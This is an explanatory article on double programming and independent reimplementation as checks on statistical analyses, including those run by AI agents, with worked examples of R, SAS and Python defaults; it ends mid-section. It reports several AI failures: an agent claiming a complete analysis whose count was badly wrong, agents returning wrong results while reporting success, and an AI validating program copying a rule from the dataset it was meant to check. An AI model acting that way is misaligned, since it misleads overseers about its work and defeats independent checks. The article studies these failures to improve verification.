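# Independent Reimplementation and Double Programming as Checks on AI-Run Analyses

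## What is double programming, and why apply it to AI analyses?

Double programming checks a statistical analysis by doing it twice. Two programmers work from the same written instructions and data, and each writes a program without seeing the other's. Comparing the two outputs shows where they differ. The practice is used mainly in clinical trials. One program is the production version, whose output goes into the trial's report. The other is the validating version, which the industry calls QC (quality control) and uses only as a check.

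According to Gupta and Sabat Stofsel (2025) in *Does SDTM Validation Really Require Double Programming?*, double programming is meant to reproduce the same dataset from a separate reading of common specifications and raw data. When the outputs differ, they write, it is usually because one programmer forgot a condition or a detail of the specification. They argue against routine use of the method, and Sabat Stofsel's company sells an alternative, but their description of the method's purpose is the usual one. The American Statistical Association's *Good Analytical Practice* (2016) adds a reason that matters more for AI-run analyses, which is that two people may interpret a written plan differently when they turn it into code.

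Double programming is common. Gamble, Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming*, surveyed the UK's registered clinical trials units. Of the 31 that replied, 24 used independent programming, and most of those used it mainly for the trial's primary outcome.

Independent reimplementation means writing an analysis again from its description, without using the original code. Double programming is the form of it used in clinical trials. Software engineers have a related technique, N-version programming, in which several teams each write their own version of a program from the same specification, and the system compares the versions' outputs or takes a majority vote.

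### From raw data to a reported table

The written instructions are called the specification. They include the statistical analysis plan (SAP), where the statisticians set out, before they know the results, how they will analyse the data. They also include a rule for each derived variable, which is a column that a program computes from other columns.

Trial data go through several conversions between the clinic and the report. Programmers first put the raw records into SDTM, the standard format for collected trial data, which uses standard names and units and one international date format. They then use the SDTM data to build datasets in ADaM, the standard format for analysis-ready data, adding derived variables such as the change in a test score since treatment began. Further programs turn the ADaM datasets into tables and figures. A second programmer can rebuild the output of any of these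 steps, and an error in an early step carries through to all the later ones.

Even a simple rule can leave choices to the programmer. *Eliminating QC Programming Duplication Through Claude AI-Assisted Independent Code Generation* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) uses public data from an Alzheimer's trial of 254 people. One derived variable is each person's treatment start date, defined as the earliest of the dose start dates in the SDTM data. But sites sometimes record only a month and a year, and the specification had no rule for partial dates. One programmer might ignore such a record, and another might fill in the first of the month.

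The choice can change the count of side effects, because an adverse event counts as "treatment-emergent" only if it began or got worse after treatment started. When Yan and Zhang had an AI model rebuild the trial's adverse-event dataset, 6 of its 1,191 records differed from the validated dataset on the treatment-emergent flag because of how partial dates were handled.

### How it differs from other checks

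Double programming uses the same data and specification as the original analysis, but with a new interpretation of the specification and new code based on it. Four other checks are easy to confuse with it.

Rerunning the same code changes almost nothing about the analysis. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and says that in many cases the results should agree almost bit for bit. A failed rerun can reveal a missing file or a change of software version, but not a wrong rule, because a program that mishandles partial dates will mishandle them the same way again. Only 2 of the 31 trials units mentioned having another statistician rerun existing code.

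Ten of the 31 units used code review, in which a second person reads the program. A reviewer can object to problems that comparing outputs would not reveal, such as a statistical model that does not suit the data. But the reviewer starts from the first programmer's interpretation and has to notice what is wrong with it. Finnemeyer and Phares, in *Next Generation QC Workflow Optimization*, a paper for the industry association PHUSE, report that trial programmers consider double programming the better method for analysis programs, which tend to be one-off and change as the data come in. This is professional opinion, unsupported by measured error rates. The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, accepts independent programming, and also accepts code review if it is combined with detailed checks of the output against the raw data.

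Testing against known answers means running a program on inputs whose correct output is already known. It can catch errors that reading the program does not reveal. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on the analysis of biological images, includes three runs by the model GPT-5.6 Sol that a judge rated procedurally sound, with scores of 0.71 to 0.87, but that scored at or near zero on the result. In one, the agent had to count cell nuclei in 27 microscope image stacks, and it reported that it had completed the full analysis. Its count was an eighth of the reference, probably because it had merged neighbouring nuclei. The agent did not look at the 27 overlay images it had produced, which would have shown the problem.

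Unlike the benchmark, a new trial has no reference to compare with, because nobody knows the right number of treatment-emergent events until someone computes it. Double programming provides a second result to compare with the first when there is no reference, which is the main reason to consider it for AI analyses too.

Repeating a study with new data helps show whether its finding is true. The National Academies call agreement between such studies replicability. Disagreement may come from chance or a different group of patients as easily as from a programming error. Double programming checks only whether the reported number follows from the data and the plan, so a trial with a bad plan can still pass.

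### How an AI agent analyses data, and why its errors look finished

An AI agent is a language model that plans, writes and runs code over many steps with little human input. Given a question and some files, it looks at the column names and a sample of rows. It decides which files to use, which records to include and which statistic would answer the question. Then it writes code, runs it, reads the output or error message, and revises the code. When a result seems right, it writes up the answer in prose.

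Dehkalani, Shankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis*, built a compact system of this kind. One model turns a clinician's question into a database query, runs it on the records of 532 infants who had lacked oxygen around birth, and drafts a reply from the results. They asked it 25 questions five times each, and it answered correctly in 83 of 125 attempts. ChatGPT without the database answered 15 correctly. Even with access to the data, the system failed in about a third of its attempts.

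Many such failures give no sign. A computer stops with an error message when it cannot carry out an instruction, but it will carry out any instruction it can, even one that doesn't fit the question. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 runs in which DS-STAR, an agent that already has a verification step, scored zero on data-analysis benchmarks. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no failure. One task asked for two top-five rankings side by side. A program combined them without specifying how to match the rows, so it paired every row in one list with every row in the other and produced a well-formed table of 25 rows.

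Someone expecting five rows would notice that immediately. Another program in the same study lost a whole year of data when it joined two tables, which can drop any row that has no match in the other table. The join ran without an error, so a reader would have to know which years should be there to notice the loss. The agents in this study ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is not among the strongest models of 2026, so the 69.8% should not be assumed to hold for better ones. The nuclei count came from a stronger model, though, and it was also wrong without any visible sign of failure.

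The prose also hides errors. Dehkalani and colleagues point out that fluent wording does not reveal whether a number came from the intended population. "The mean birth weight was 3.3 kg" reads the same whether the query included every infant or only those who came back for a scan.

### The price of a second version

Teams used to decide how much of an analysis to double program based on the resources it would take. Yan and Zhang cite an estimate that QC takes 30–50% of all programming effort in trials, and Finnemeyer and Phares list the demand on resources first among the method's problems.

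AI has sharply cut the time this takes. In Yan and Zhang's test, Anthropic's model Claude rebuilt five ADaM datasets in about 84 minutes, including 46 minutes in which a person read the model's plans and resolved the ambiguities it had flagged. Further refinement took another 10 to 15 minutes. People who know the datasets estimate that the same work would take three to five programmer-days by hand. The manual work wasn't timed, but the AI-assisted process would still be faster even if that estimate were considerably too high.

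Outside trials, Imre, Németh and Nagy (*Evaluation of Off-the-Shelf Agent-Based AI Tool Claude Code for Rapid Replication*) gave an agent only the published paper and supplement for an economic model of dementia prevention in Sweden. It rebuilt the model within an hour for less than two dollars, and every result they list was within 4% of the published one. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, obtained 69 attempts at a single specification, which would once have required 69 programmers. The main limit now is the time people have to read the plans and investigate the differences.

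### Mismatch and match

Two versions of an analysis mismatch if their outputs contain at least one discrepancy, which is a difference larger than the agreed tolerance. Otherwise, they match. The rebuilt dementia model, for example, gave 47,425 cases under usual care, 1,128 more than the published model's 46,297. An economist may accept that difference, but a trial programmer who found the same gap between two patient counts would treat it as a discrepancy and look for the cause.

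A discrepancy does not show which version is wrong. One or both programs may have a bug, or they may use software with different default settings. If neither has a bug, the specification may be at fault, as with the partial dates, where both treatments are defensible until someone writes a rule. Reconciliation means finding the cause and deciding which version, or the specification, must change.

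When the outputs match, there is nothing to reconcile and the work moves on. Both versions may be right, but both programmers may also have made the same mistake. If both filled in the first of the month where the statisticians had meant to leave the record out, the outputs agree on every record and every affected record is wrong. The comparison does not detect this false agreement. Finnemeyer and Phares describe the same weakness in human work, where both programmers develop from the same SAP, specifications and source data, so a misunderstanding of any of these can get past the check.

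### Two meanings of "independent"

A match is stronger evidence when the two versions are more independent, but people use "independent" to mean two things. Operational independence means that the second programmer has no access to the first one's code, logs or conversation. Statistical independence means that one version being wrong does not change the chance that the other is wrong. A company can enforce operational independence with passwords, but not statistical independence, which depends on where the errors come from.

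Suppose two pupils sit the same maths exam in separate rooms, so neither can copy. The same teacher taught them both that −3² equals 9, when by the usual convention it equals −9, and both write 9. An examiner who had no answer key and could only compare the two papers would see that they agree. The pupils were operationally independent because they worked separately, but their answers to this question were not statistically independent because they had learned the same mistake.

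If each of two versions is wrong one time in 20 and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong one time in 400. But if they always go wrong together, both will still be wrong one time in 20, and the second version adds nothing. Error correlation is how much more often two versions are wrong together than they would be if their errors were unrelated.

Yan and Zhang's design gives the validating model its own session and credentials, and lets it see only the specification and the SDTM data. They claim only operational independence for this, since two sessions of one model share the same weights (the numbers fixed by training) and will tend to misread a specification in the same way. Even operational independence has to be enforced. In their test, the specification had no threshold for pooling small trial sites, and the program Claude wrote took the rule from the reference dataset it was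 supposed to check. An automated code review caught this, and they write that in real use the barrier between the sessions would have blocked it.

Using a model from another company may help, but it does not guarantee unrelated errors. Ron and colleagues say that agents from different vendors still have things in common, including the specification and overlapping training data. Dehkalani and colleagues have Claude check ChatGPT's work and call the check independent, by which they explicitly mean operational separation. Their checker reads the first model's query and result but never writes its own query, so it is a code reviewer rather than a second programmer.

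Two human programmers can lose their independence by looking at each other's output. According to Finnemeyer and Phares, the validating programmer typically checks the work against the production results, occasionally sees the production code, and at worst reverse-engineers the first programmer's numbers, including the errors. The pair may then lose the benefit of their different habits of reading a specification. Two isolated sessions of the same model don't see each other's output, but they can still misread the specification in the same way.

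## How is double programming done in clinical trials?

Double programming starts with a written description of what the dataset should contain, because two programmers cannot build the same dataset without one. It ends with a record of the checks, because the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) has to be able to show an inspector how it checked each result. The example below follows a simple variable, baseline blood pressure, through all the steps, using invented participants and readings.

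### From the plan to two programs

Suppose a trial tests a drug for high blood pressure. The main analysis in its statistical analysis plan compares changes from baseline in systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading. The plan defines baseline as the last value before the first dose.

Someone on the team then writes the variable specification, with an entry for each column of the analysis dataset. A careful entry for baseline would cover readings missing a time or a result. In this trial, the entry only repeats the plan's definition.

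The lead programmer also adds the dataset to a tracker, often a spreadsheet. *Assessing Performance of Risk-based Testing* (Randall and Coar, 2020) recommends that the tracker list the source data, both programs, both programmers, and the date and outcome of the check. It also recommends that the lead enter a risk level for each item and choose a checking method to suit that level.

Both programmers receive the same data:

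| Participant | First dose | Time of reading | Systolic pressure (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 10 March, 09:30 | 3 March, 09:10 | 148 |
| 101 | 10 March, 09:30 | 10 March, 08:50 | 142 |
| 101 | 10 March, 09:30 | 17 March, 09:05 | 130 |
| 102 | 11 March, 10:15 | 4 March, 10:00 | 156 |
| 102 | 11 March, 10:15 | 11 March, no time | 150 |
| 103 | 12 March, 09:00 | 5 March, 08:45 | 151 |
| 103 | 12 March, 09:00 | 9 March, 09:20 | no result |

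The production programmer keeps each participant's readings from days before the first dose, sorts them by date and takes the last row. The validating programmer compares clock times as well as dates. This second program drops any row without a pressure or a time, and then takes the last row before the dose. Neither program produces an error message, but they give different baselines:

| Participant | Production version | Validating version |
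|---|---|---|
| 101 | 148 | 142 |
| 102 | 156 | 156 |
| 103 | blank | 151 |

Teams differ in how strictly they separate the two programmers. In *Internal replication of computational workflows in scientific research*, Benjamin-Chung, Colford and colleagues (2020) describe the rules they used in two large trials of water, sanitation, handwashing and nutrition programmes in Bangladesh and Kenya. Their analysts could see each other's datasets and results while tracking down differences, but could not share code until the results matched.

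The same team hid the treatment groups from the programmers. Before the analysis, a separate analyst shuffled the labels showing which treatment each participant had received, so neither programmer could tell whether a choice made a treatment look better. The team ran the finished programs on the true labels only after the two versions agreed.

### Comparing the outputs

A third program compares the two datasets. Scian, a contract research firm, uses PROC COMPARE, a procedure in the statistics package SAS that can match rows by participant and list the values that differ. The programmers also have to confirm that both datasets contain the same participants and columns, because a row that exists in only one dataset has no matching row to compare it with.

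Counts and dates should match exactly. For statistical estimates, the team can set a tolerance in advance. Benjamin-Chung and colleagues suggest making it small enough that any remaining difference wouldn't appear in the published paper.

In the blood pressure trial, the comparison lists participants 101 and 103. The discrepancy for participant 103 comes from a bug that treated an empty result as a value, and the production programmer fixes it. Participant 101 needs a decision from the statistician, because "before" in the specification could mean an earlier day or an earlier time. The choice affects the results, since this participant's pressure a week after the first dose was 130, a fall of 18 from one baseline and 12 from the other. The statistician chooses clock times, somebody updates the specification, and both programs run again. This process repeats until no discrepancies remain.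 Each time, the validating programmer returns to the specification instead of adjusting the code to match the production value.

The comparison shows no discrepancy for participant 102, because both programs ignored the reading with no recorded time. If the nurse took that reading before the dose, the correct baseline is 150 and both versions are wrong.

Log review might catch this. SAS writes a log as it runs, with notes about anything irregular. Gupta and Sabat Stofsel list notes that programmers should look for, including those about missing values, automatic data conversions and conflicts in merging datasets. A note that the validating program had produced a missing value while combining dates with times would lead a careful reader to participant 102.

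In addition to the comparison, Scian's staff check a random sample of participants' records against the raw data and run Pinnacle 21, a program that tests datasets against the rules of the data standard and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Such a format check would accept a baseline of either 148 or 142, so it can't show which value is correct.

### Sign-off and retained records

Once the comparison and the logs are clean, the validating programmer enters the outcome in the tracker and the lead signs off the dataset. Randall and Coar want the tracker to record any problems found as well as the final pass. Whoever programs the next trial could learn from an entry explaining why participant 101's baseline changed, but not from a list of passes.

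Sign-off is rarely final, because data keep arriving and the same program may run many times before the trial ends. In Randall and Coar's process, the lead records whether each run uses new, modified or unchanged code. They suggest that reading the logs may be enough if neither the code nor the structure of the data has changed.

### What the rules require

The main international rule is the guideline on good clinical practice, E6(R3), from ICH, the council that harmonises drug regulators' technical requirements. Section 3.16.2 covers statistical programming. *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked* (Galio, 2026) reports that the FDA released its final guidance supporting the guideline in September 2025.

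Under this section, sponsors should ensure "appropriate and documented quality control of statistical programming and data analysis". ICH gives sample size calculations and the outputs for the trial report as examples of what this covers. It does not define "appropriate" or mention a second programmer. In the section on data handling, it tells sponsors to focus their quality control on the more critical data.

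ICH also asks for traceability. In the blood pressure trial, an inspector should be able to trace the fall of 12 for participant 101 to the baseline of 142, and that baseline to the reading at 08:50 on 10 March. Sponsors should keep the programming records for every reported result, including records of the checks. Each output should be timestamped, linked to the program that made it, and protected against later changes.

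The MHRA's *Good Clinical Practice Guide* of 2012 is more specific. Gamble and colleagues summarise it as accepting, besides independent programming and code review with output checks, the reuse of already validated code, checking and keeping the software's logs, checking newly derived variables, and reviewing the formulae in any spreadsheet used for analysis.

The MHRA guide is unusual in naming methods. Finnemeyer, Phares and their PHUSE working group reviewed guidelines from ICH and from the US, European, UK and Japanese regulators, and found that most set out principles without prescribing how to validate a statistical program. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency refer sponsors to ICH on this subject. Double programming is therefore not a regulatory requirement, as Gupta and Sabat Stofsel say, but a sponsor that drops it still has to document some other adequate check.

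The guidelines are also hard to apply because a trial program is partly software and partly a statistical analysis, and ICH deals with these in separate sections. A company may use the same macro, a reusable piece of code, to find the baseline in every trial it runs, and it can test that macro like any other software. But the program for one trial usually combines such macros with code copied from earlier studies and code written for that trial. Finnemeyer and Phares say that validating such a program should confirm that the analysis is correct for that trial's data, and need not show that the program would work on other data.

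### What trial teams do

Industry practice is more uniform than the rules. Finnemeyer and Phares's working group surveyed programmers at drug companies, biotechnology companies and contract research firms. Respondents consistently used full QC, the most thorough level of checking, for datasets in the standard formats. For tables and figures, their methods ranged from an independent review to three separately coded versions. The group doesn't give the survey's sample size, so it is weak evidence of how common each method is. A separate public LinkedIn survey drew 48 responses. In its preliminary results, 25% of respondents wanted more investment in QC tools, and 20% complained of mismatched processes and systems.

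Gamble and colleagues' survey of UK trials units is older, from October 2017, but has a clearer sample, with replies from 31 of the 48 registered units. Almost all (97%) routinely validated the programs for their final analyses, but only 57% did so for interim analyses, which can lead a committee to stop a trial early. Only 3 of the 24 units that used independent programming said a formal risk assessment had guided how they applied it.

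Gamble and colleagues see a case for concentrating on the primary outcome, as most of these units did, since it is what changes medical practice. Their objection is that this leaves other risks unexamined, such as an important secondary outcome that takes complicated code to derive. After two workshops, the second of which an MHRA inspector attended, they proposed matching the check to the type of program:

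| Type of program | Check proposed by Gamble and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Randomisation | Validation in every case, with more for complex methods |
| Exploring the data | None |
| Complex data-cleaning checks | A test on a modified dataset, to see whether the program finds the problems |
| Derived variables and analysis populations | Independent programming if complex; output checks and code review if simple |
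| Monitoring reports during the trial | Independent programming for key variables such as safety and the primary outcome; output and log checks for less critical ones; none for simple recruitment counts |
| Interim and final analyses | Independent programming for the primary outcome, safety and complex secondary outcomes; a second program, a code check or both for the rest |

Finnemeyer and Phares propose a grid for the same purpose. A team scores each dataset or table on how likely a programming mistake is and how much harm it would do, and reserves full QC for those that score high on both. The dataset with one row of key facts per participant scores high on both because its derivations are complex and every later result depends on it. Medical history scores low for harm because it has little influence on later results. A vital-signs dataset, which would contain baseline blood pressure,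 scores in the middle.

These scores are judgements and can be wrong. Finnemeyer and Phares give the adverse-event dataset as an example of low likelihood, because it has a simple structure and few derivations. But in Yan and Zhang's test, the missing rule for partial dates caused differences in the adverse-event dataset.

### The dispute over cost

Defenders of double programming argue that ordinary software validation, with its test cases and release procedures, takes a lot of effort for analysis programs, most of which are written for a single study. They say a second version tests the program on the only data it has to handle. Finnemeyer and Phares add that double programming gives a sponsor something easy to show a regulator.

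Critics mostly accept double programming for the important results. Randall and Coar call full independent reproduction imperative for a primary endpoint or key safety data, but they object to using it everywhere. In their experience, the first hours of checking improve quality a great deal and later hours add little. They have seen teams spend days verifying derived variables that never appeared in a report. Their graph of effort against quality illustrates this experience and contains no measurements. Finnemeyer and Phares make a similar argument and suggest that fear of errors leads programming groups to choose the most thorough method by default.

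Gupta and Sabat Stofsel go furthest. They write that up to 80% of SDTM domains (the separate datasets for demographics, laboratory results and so on) follow a standard form, so sponsors could automate them with minimal checking. They give no source for the 80% figure. They say the remaining domains and complex variables would still need double programming. Later in the paper, however, they advise even the most cautious sponsors to replace double programming with software that traces each variable through the code to the raw data. Sabat Stofsel's company, Verisian, sells such software. *Ready for Next Level SDTMs and ADaMs Compliance with End-to-End Processing?* (Gupta and Sabat Stofsel, 2026) repeats the recommendation, again without measured error rates.

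In the blood pressure example, tracing software would show which readings and dates the production program used. The tool Gupta and Sabat Stofsel describe also tracks counts of missing values, which could expose participant 103's blank baseline. But 148 is an ordinary blood pressure, so no check of averages or ranges would draw attention to participant 101. Somebody would have to read the traced rule and ask why it ignored clock times. The validating programmer exposed the problem unintentionally, by interpreting the same sentence differently.

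Risk-based checking has its own drawbacks. Gamble and colleagues concede that the risk assessment takes experienced statisticians' time and that some people will see it as bureaucracy. Randall and Coar say that a team can defend a risk-based system only with proof that it works. They recommend that the team record who found each error, at what stage, by what method and, if the routine check missed it, why. Whether programmers keep honest records depends on management, since they may leave out errors that could count against them in a performance review.

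Neither side has good figures for the cost. Benjamin-Chung and colleagues say a second analysis can double the staff time. PHUSE's *QC Workflow Optimisation* (2025), the page for Finnemeyer and Phares's project, still lists the cost of QC as a question to investigate.

### How many errors does it find?

Very few counts have been published of the errors that double programming catches. In *Probability of Undetectable Error in Independent Dual Programming Validation*, Zheng, of the drug company Takeda, found no research on how reliable the method is. Gamble and colleagues later asked trials units which methods they used but did not report how many errors those methods had caught. In another later paper, Randall and Coar explain in detail how to collect error statistics but present none.

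Benjamin-Chung and colleagues carried out eight replications covering 32 outcomes in the Bangladesh and Kenya trials, and report finding errors at every stage of the analysis. They describe several errors but give no total. In one case, a statistical model needed to treat the month of data collection as separate categories, but one analyst entered it as a number from 1 to 12, which makes the model assume that the outcome rises or falls steadily from January to December. The two analysts could not match their results until they found this error.

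Another of their discrepancies arose because two analysts converted children's ages from days to months using different figures for the average length of a month, and neither was clearly at fault. The small differences affected the scores that compare a child's height with the norm for that age, and they mattered most for effects on the border of statistical significance. These cases show that double programming can catch mistakes that would change a published result, but not how often it does, or how many of the same mistakes a code reviewer would have caught for less money.

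Without field data, Zheng built a mathematical model. It divides a program into many small steps and assumes that each programmer makes mistakes at random, independently of the other. If only one programmer gets a step wrong, the comparison detects the mistake. If both get the same step wrong, the model counts the error as undetectable. Suppose each programmer gets 1 step in 100 wrong in a program of 6,000 steps. On average, about 119 steps will have one mistake and fewer than one step will have two.

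Those reassuring numbers depend on the assumption that the two programmers' mistakes are unrelated. Zheng's simulations generate errors under the same assumption, so their close fit to the formula confirms only the algebra. Zheng also says that most undetectable errors in practice come from algorithms and data-handling conventions, which both programmers take from the same study documents. Participant 102's baseline would be an error of this kind.

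In Zheng's model, careless programmers produce more discrepancies and also more undetected errors, so a long list of resolved discrepancies in a tracker is a reason to look harder at the rows that matched.

A raw count of discrepancies would also overstate what the method achieves, because some of the bugs are in the validating version. If the validating programmer had been the one to keep participant 103's empty reading, the comparison would have listed the same discrepancy, but fixing it would not have changed the trial's report. To measure the benefit, a sponsor would need to count the errors corrected in production results that less laborious checks had missed, along with the errors found after the two versions had matched. A tracker like the one Randall and Coar recommend could supply both numbers.

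## Why do R, SAS and Python disagree on the same method?

Until recently, trial programmers almost always wrote the production and validating versions in the same language, usually SAS. Many companies now also use R, and some use Python. When the two versions are in different languages, their outputs can differ even if neither has a bug.

Jen, Varney and colleagues (2023) explain in *Key Considerations When Understanding Differences in Statistical Methodology Implementations Across Programming Languages* that a specification names a method, but running it requires many smaller decisions, such as how to round a half or handle two deaths on the same day. If the programmer doesn't make these decisions, the software uses its defaults. The defaults in SAS and R differ, so the two programs can give different results that are each correct according to their own documentation.

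Their paper introduced CAMIS (Comparing Analysis Method Implementations in Software), a project whose volunteers run the same methods in different software and publish the differences. According to CAMIS's *About* page, the volunteers come from PHUSE, the American Statistical Association and two other professional bodies.

### Rounding and default formulas

Suppose a table reports whole percentages, and 1 participant in 8 had a headache, which is 12.5%. SAS's round() gives 13 because it rounds halves away from zero, while R's gives 12 because it rounds them to the nearest even number. CAMIS's *R v SAS rounding* page lists functions that remove the difference. In SAS, rounde() rounds halves to even, as R's round() does, and in R, round5() from the cards package rounds them away from zero, as SAS's does. Python's built-in round() follows the same rule as R's, according to the documentation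 for scrutiny, an R package for checking published statistics.

Rounding to even avoids inflating results on average. Jen and colleagues believe nobody in trial reporting had asked which rule to use until the two languages gave different results.

Two Python programs can also disagree. *Comparing programming languages for data analytics* points out that most commercial packages offer one way to run a procedure, while open-source languages have several libraries for it. Take participant 101's blood pressure readings from the earlier example: 148, 142 and 130. Their squared distances from the mean of 140 add up to 168. To get the standard deviation, Python's NumPy library by default divides 168 by the number of readings, 3, and takes the square root, which gives 7.5. The pandas library divides by one less than the number of readings, as R and SAS do, and gives 9.2. The difference would be hardly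 noticeable with hundreds of readings, and setting NumPy's ddof option to 1 removes it.

Logistic regression, a model for yes-or-no outcomes, can produce a much larger gap. The popular Python machine-learning library scikit-learn applies regularisation by default, according to its documentation page for *LogisticRegression*. Regularisation pulls the estimated effects towards zero, which often improves predictions but is a problem in a trial, where the size of the effect is the result. The standard functions in R and SAS do not regularise by default.

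Suppose 15 of 20 treated patients recover, and 5 of 20 untreated patients do. The odds of recovery are 3 to 1 with treatment and 1 to 3 without, so the odds ratio is 9. R and SAS give 9, but scikit-learn with its default settings gives about 4.4.

A programmer can turn the regularisation off, but the settings for it are changing. The current scikit-learn documentation marks the "penalty" option as deprecated, so a later version will remove it. The documentation for the development version also deprecates C, which sets the strength of the regularisation, in favour of a setting called alpha. A Python script that matches R today may need different options after an update.

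Some default adjustments are smaller. R-bloggers' *Is round(0.5) 0 or 1?* (2024) runs a test of proportions on the same numbers in R, Python and Stata, another statistics package, and gets slightly different p-values. By default, R applies a continuity correction, which accounts for counts being whole numbers. With the correction turned off, R's result matches Stata's.

### Missing values

One of participant 103's readings in the blood pressure trial was blank. SAS procedures often leave such a blank out of an average. In R, one blank usually makes the average missing unless the programmer adds the option na.rm=TRUE (Zhang and Zhang, 2026, *Improving AI SAS-to-R Code Migration via an Intermediate Design Document Layer*).

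A wrong count is harder to spot than the missing average that R returns. SAS treats a missing number as smaller than any actual number, so a rule that flags pressures below 90 also flags participant 103's blank. The same comparison gives "missing" in R and normally "false" in pandas. Three programmers could therefore translate "systolic pressure below 90" word for word and get different counts of participants with low blood pressure. SAS's count is clearly wrong here, but the programmer has to know how SAS treats missing numbers to prevent the error.

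### A median that R reports and SAS does not

CAMIS's *R vs SAS* page on survival analysis has a small example in which one language reports a result and the other doesn't. In a trial of ten people, five have the event being studied, on days 54, 75, 77, 84 and 87. The other five leave on days 92, 103, 105, 112 and 118 without having had it. Statisticians call them "censored" because nobody knows whether or when they had the event later.

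Both languages use the Kaplan-Meier method to estimate the share of people who are still event-free. On each day with an event, the method multiplies the previous estimate by the share of those still being followed who did not have the event:

| Day | People being followed | Events | Estimated share event-free afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 10 | 1 | 1 × 9/10 = 0.9 |
| 75 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8 |
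| 77 | 8 | 1 | 0.8 × 7/8 = 0.7 |
| 84 | 7 | 1 | 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6 |
| 87 | 6 | 1 | 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5 |

Nobody has an event after day 87, so the estimate stays at exactly 0.5 until the last person leaves on day 118.

The median survival time is the point at which half the people have had the event. Here the curve reaches one half on day 87 and then runs flat, so every point on the flat stretch qualifies as the median. R Documentation's *quantile.survfit* page says that R reports the midpoint of the stretch. R takes day 118 as the end of the stretch and reports (87 + 118) / 2 = 102.5.

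SAS looks for the first event time at which the estimate is below 0.5. SAS also uses a midpoint, but only for a flat stretch between two event times, according to SAS's *The LIFETEST Procedure*. Day 118 is not an event time, and the estimate never falls below 0.5, so SAS reports "NE" (not evaluable).

Both rules are defensible, though R's median can, oddly, change even when every event happens on the same day as before. If the last person had stayed until day 200, still without an event, R's median would have risen to 143.5. If that person had instead experienced the event on day 118, the flat stretch would have ended at an event, and both rules would give 102.5.

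Even R's rule is hard to apply exactly. Computers store fractions with limited precision, so the product in the last row of the table may come out very slightly above or below 0.5. Terry Therneau, who wrote R's survival package, explained on a mailing list that such an error could move the reported median to either end of the flat stretch, and said he could do nothing to fix it (Therneau 2014, *median survival*). But R now accepts any value within a small tolerance of 0.5. Someone who writes the method from the textbook formula could easily leave the tolerance out.

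CAMIS also compares SAS and R estimates of the share of people still event-free on day 120, two days after the last person left the study. SAS again reports "not evaluable", while R reports 0.5, the last value it has. But the R code uses the "extend" option, which requests estimates beyond the end of the data. Without it, R would give no estimate for day 120 either, so the programmer's choice of option causes this difference.

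### Tied deaths, intervals and stopping rules

The ten-person example depends on the coincidence that the curve stops at exactly one half. Differences in how survival models treat ties and calculate intervals are more common. Jen and colleagues show several of these differences in an analysis of 500 heart attack patients divided into two groups.

R and SAS can give different hazard ratios for the same Cox model because their defaults handle tied survival times differently. The hazard ratio is the death rate in one group relative to the other. To estimate it, the model compares each patient who dies with everyone still at risk at that time. If two patients have the same recorded survival time, the data don't show who died first, so it is unclear which of them to leave out of the at-risk group for the second death. SAS uses Breslow's method by default, which counts both patients as at risk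 for both deaths. R defaults to Efron's, which reduces the at-risk total for the second death. If ten patients have equal risks and two die on the same day, Breslow's method counts ten at risk both times, while Efron's counts ten and then nine.

Efron's method is more accurate when there are many ties. Breslow's is easier to program, so most software implemented it first and kept it as the default to avoid changing old results. The choice barely matters in the heart attack data, where the hazard ratio is 0.583 in R and 0.584 in SAS.

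The confidence intervals differ more. In the smaller group of patients, both languages put median survival at 2.37 years, but R's 95% interval runs from 1.27 to 4.24 years and SAS's from 1.15 to 3.77. Each language converts the survival estimates to another scale, calculates the interval there, and converts it back. R uses a logarithm, while SAS uses the logarithm of a logarithm ("log-log"), which keeps the limits for a survival probability between 0 and 1. In simulations, though, intervals from the log scale have generally contained the true value closer to 95% of the time, which is why R uses it.

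R and SAS can also give slightly different estimates for a Cox model because they stop calculating at different points. No formula gives the estimate directly, so the software starts with a guess and improves it step by step. R stops when the relative change in the log partial likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits, is below 1e-9. SAS stops when a measure based on the slope of the log partial likelihood is below 1e-8. The programmer can set SAS to use R's criterion.

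R and SAS both offer a method for ties called "exact", but R's "exact" corresponds to SAS's "discrete", and R has no equivalent of SAS's "exact". Two programmers who both choose "exact" to resolve a discrepancy could therefore introduce another.

Most of these differences disappear once the programmers choose the same options:

| Choice | R's default | SAS's default | After aligning the options |
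|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding 12.5 | 12 | 13 | Identical |
| Ties in a Cox model | Efron | Breslow | Identical |
| Interval for a survival estimate | Log | Log-log | Identical |
| Stopping criterion | 1e-9, on the fit | 1e-8, on the slope | Closer, sometimes identical to the last digit |
| Median when the curve ends flat at 0.5 | Midpoint (102.5) | Not evaluable | Still different |

Linear mixed models, which analyse repeated measurements from the same people, can also give different results in R and SAS. CAMIS's *R vs SAS* page for these models finds that the estimated treatment effects usually agree closely once the groups are coded in the same way. But the estimates of how much people vary may not match exactly, because R and SAS use different algorithms to find them. R's lme4 package may also warn that one of these estimates is effectively zero when SAS does not.

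For repeated yes-or-no outcomes, CAMIS's *Generalised Linear Mixed Models (GLMM) and Generalised Estimating Equations (GEE)* traces differences to how each function calculates standard errors and degrees of freedom. SAS usually has an option for the desired method, but an R programmer may need another package or an extra step.

### When a model fails to fit

The survival results differ only slightly because every program succeeds in fitting its model. *Six Packages, One Estimator* (Cunningham, 2026) shows how much more results can differ when some fits fail. Scott Cunningham, an economist at Baylor University, used Anthropic's agent Claude Code to run the same analysis in six packages, two each in R, Stata and Python.

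The data cover Brazilian municipalities that opened mental health centres at different times between 2002 and 2016. The analysis uses difference-in-differences to estimate the centres' effect on homicide rates, comparing the change in places that opened a centre with the change over the same period in places that had not yet opened one. Cunningham ran 16 specifications with different sets of background variables, from none to all 29, so Claude wrote 96 scripts.

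Without background variables, the six estimates ranged only from 0.3105 to 0.3122. They separated when Cunningham added variables, above all a population trend with values around 10 billion. The table shows five of the packages:

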